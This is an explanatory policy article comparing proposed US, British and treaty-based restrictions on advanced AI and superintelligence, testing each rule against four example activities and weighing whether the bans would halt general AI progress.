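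The US pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend on how quickly the government could hire. Congress approved the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following March, but the government built it mostly from existing agencies. A department that needed hundreds of new AI specialists could take much longer, especially since AI companies would compete for the same people. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, a form of licence. The restriction on large models would then depend on how strictly the department granted charters.

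A bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed in March 2026 would limit computing power less selectively, by halting construction of new AI data centres. Companies use the same data centres to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, so the halt would make ordinary services scarcer along with dangerous ones.

### Restricting research

If a paper shows how to train a model with half as many operations, a developer who stays just below 10^24 operations can produce a model that used to take almost 2 × 10^24. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make advanced AI more capable or cheaper to train. This is the broadest of the four kinds of rule. It largely abandons the separation between dangerous AI and the rest of machine learning, because more efficient training is one of the field's most common goals, and the same discoveries help both a hospital training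 its own network and a company trying to build superintelligence.

The treaty's drafters accept this loss because they think the alternative is much worse. The institute expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and nobody knows how much more capable a model would have to be before it became that dangerous. A limit that is too low deprives people of useful technology they could still develop later, but a limit that is too high may leave them no chance to correct it. On those assumptions, it makes sense to set the limit well below the level likely to be dangerous and to restrict research that would weaken the limit. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or that there will be clear warnings first, has much less reason to accept the loss.

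A ban on publishing research would also face a legal challenge in the US, where a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the constitutional protection of free speech covers computer source code. Supporters of a ban can cite a 1954 law that lets the government restrict information about nuclear weapon design, even when a private citizen works it out. But that law covers a small field with few civilian readers, whereas thousands of people in universities and ordinary companies work on training methods.

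ControlAI's draft restricts a narrower kind of research. It criminalizes pursuing AI that carries out AI research with substantial autonomy, but permits most research done by people. However, researchers could also be prosecuted for helping to develop superintelligence, and showing that their work was part of a project with another purpose would not be a defence.

### Four activities under five rules

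Applying each rule to the same four activities makes the differences easier to see. The first is a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The second is a coding assistant that writes and tests programs on a customer's computer. The third is a new general model, trained with 10^26 operations, that can browse the web and run software. The fourth is a paper in which human researchers explain how to train language models with half the usual computing power.

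| | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's draft of Sobel's bill | 2025 statement | Aguirre's rule | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | **Unclear**: allowed unless it counts as "uplift" for weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed up to 10^24 operations, with monitoring from 10^22 |
| Coding assistant | **Unclear**: depends on its size and how courts read the precursor characteristics | **Unclear**: allowed with precautions, but better hacking could count against its developer | Allowed | **Unclear**: depends on how general and autonomous it is | Existing ones allowed, new ones only below the limit |
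| New general model with tools | Paused, then allowed with a charter unless it is superintelligence | **Unclear**: depends on its precursor skills | Allowed unless it is superintelligence; **unclear** how to test this | Tightest restrictions if it is strong in all three properties | Forbidden |
| Paper on efficient training | Probably allowed | **Unclear**: allowed unless it recklessly helps someone build superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |

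The proposed bans would mostly permit the protein-structure model because it is small and acts only when a scientist uses it. The one uncertain verdict depends on the meaning of "uplift". Knowing a protein's shape can help someone design a vaccine, but it might also help someone alter a toxin. If "uplift" means any help at all, the ban could apply to a lot of biology software, though most of that software should remain permitted if the word means a large increase in what a person could do. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, a model's purpose doesn't matter unless the drafters' exemptions apply, so the treaty could forbid a very large protein model that no one considers dangerous.

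Of the products considered, the coding assistant is the one whose status under the proposed bans is least certain. The experiments and comparisons also give the least confidence that a developer can separate its useful skills from its dangerous ones. A legislator could clarify the wording by setting an exact limit on hacking ability, but the limit would either ban good coding assistants or permit models like Opus 5, which is very good at finding software flaws.

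The rules differ most in how they treat the general model. The treaty would stop it because of its size, regardless of its developer's safety measures. Under the US bill, the developer would have to wait and then persuade a regulator. In Britain, the developer could go ahead if it took the required precautions and the model's hacking, persuasion and other listed skills did not improve much. A leading model with tools seems unlikely to meet that second condition.

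Only the treaty clearly restricts the paper. ControlAI's draft could apply to it if a court decided that the researchers had recklessly helped someone towards superintelligence, but one paper on efficiency would probably not create a substantial risk by itself. If AI agents had chosen the paper's methods without a person approving each major stage, anyone who had deliberately set out to automate research in that way could face the same penalty under the draft as someone who built superintelligence.

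### Whether general progress would end

Supporters of the bills say the legislation would not stop AI in general. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, claims that other AI development would continue under a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call reports that Casar made a similar point about his own bill and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs".

Miotti's claim is easiest to defend for specialised tools. Under all five rules, a company could keep improving software that reads X-rays or predicts protein shapes, as long as its models stayed fairly small and did not help with weapons. The claim is harder to defend for general models. Under ControlAI's draft, developers could improve these models only if they kept the precursor skills nearly constant, and no developer has shown that this is possible for hacking. If it proved impossible, the British government would have to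 allow some improvement in hacking or stop much of the progress in coding.

Under the US bill's pause, developers could still train general models below 10^25 operations, and those models would improve with better methods. Customers would get new abilities years later than they otherwise would, which is a serious loss, but critics who say the bill would end general progress are exaggerating the pause's effect. The permanent ban, by contrast, would stop general models once they exceeded human performance in most domains. By then they could already be far more useful than today's. How much further progress the ban would prevent depends on which humans and domains count.

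The critics are nearly right about the draft treaty, because its drafters want general models to stop advancing. Some progress could still come from better software around existing models and from narrow applications.

A national ban could also give up this progress without removing the danger, if developers elsewhere continued. ControlAI's draft applies only to work done at least partly in Britain. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one. Both bills would order their governments to seek an international ban, but would impose the national restrictions without waiting for one. If developers in China kept training larger models, American customers would lose the benefits during the pause and still be exposed to a dangerous system built there. A supporter could reply that most of the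 leading developers are American, so a US pause would still slow the most advanced work and give negotiators time. That argument is weaker if Chinese developers are close behind or could catch up before a treaty took effect.
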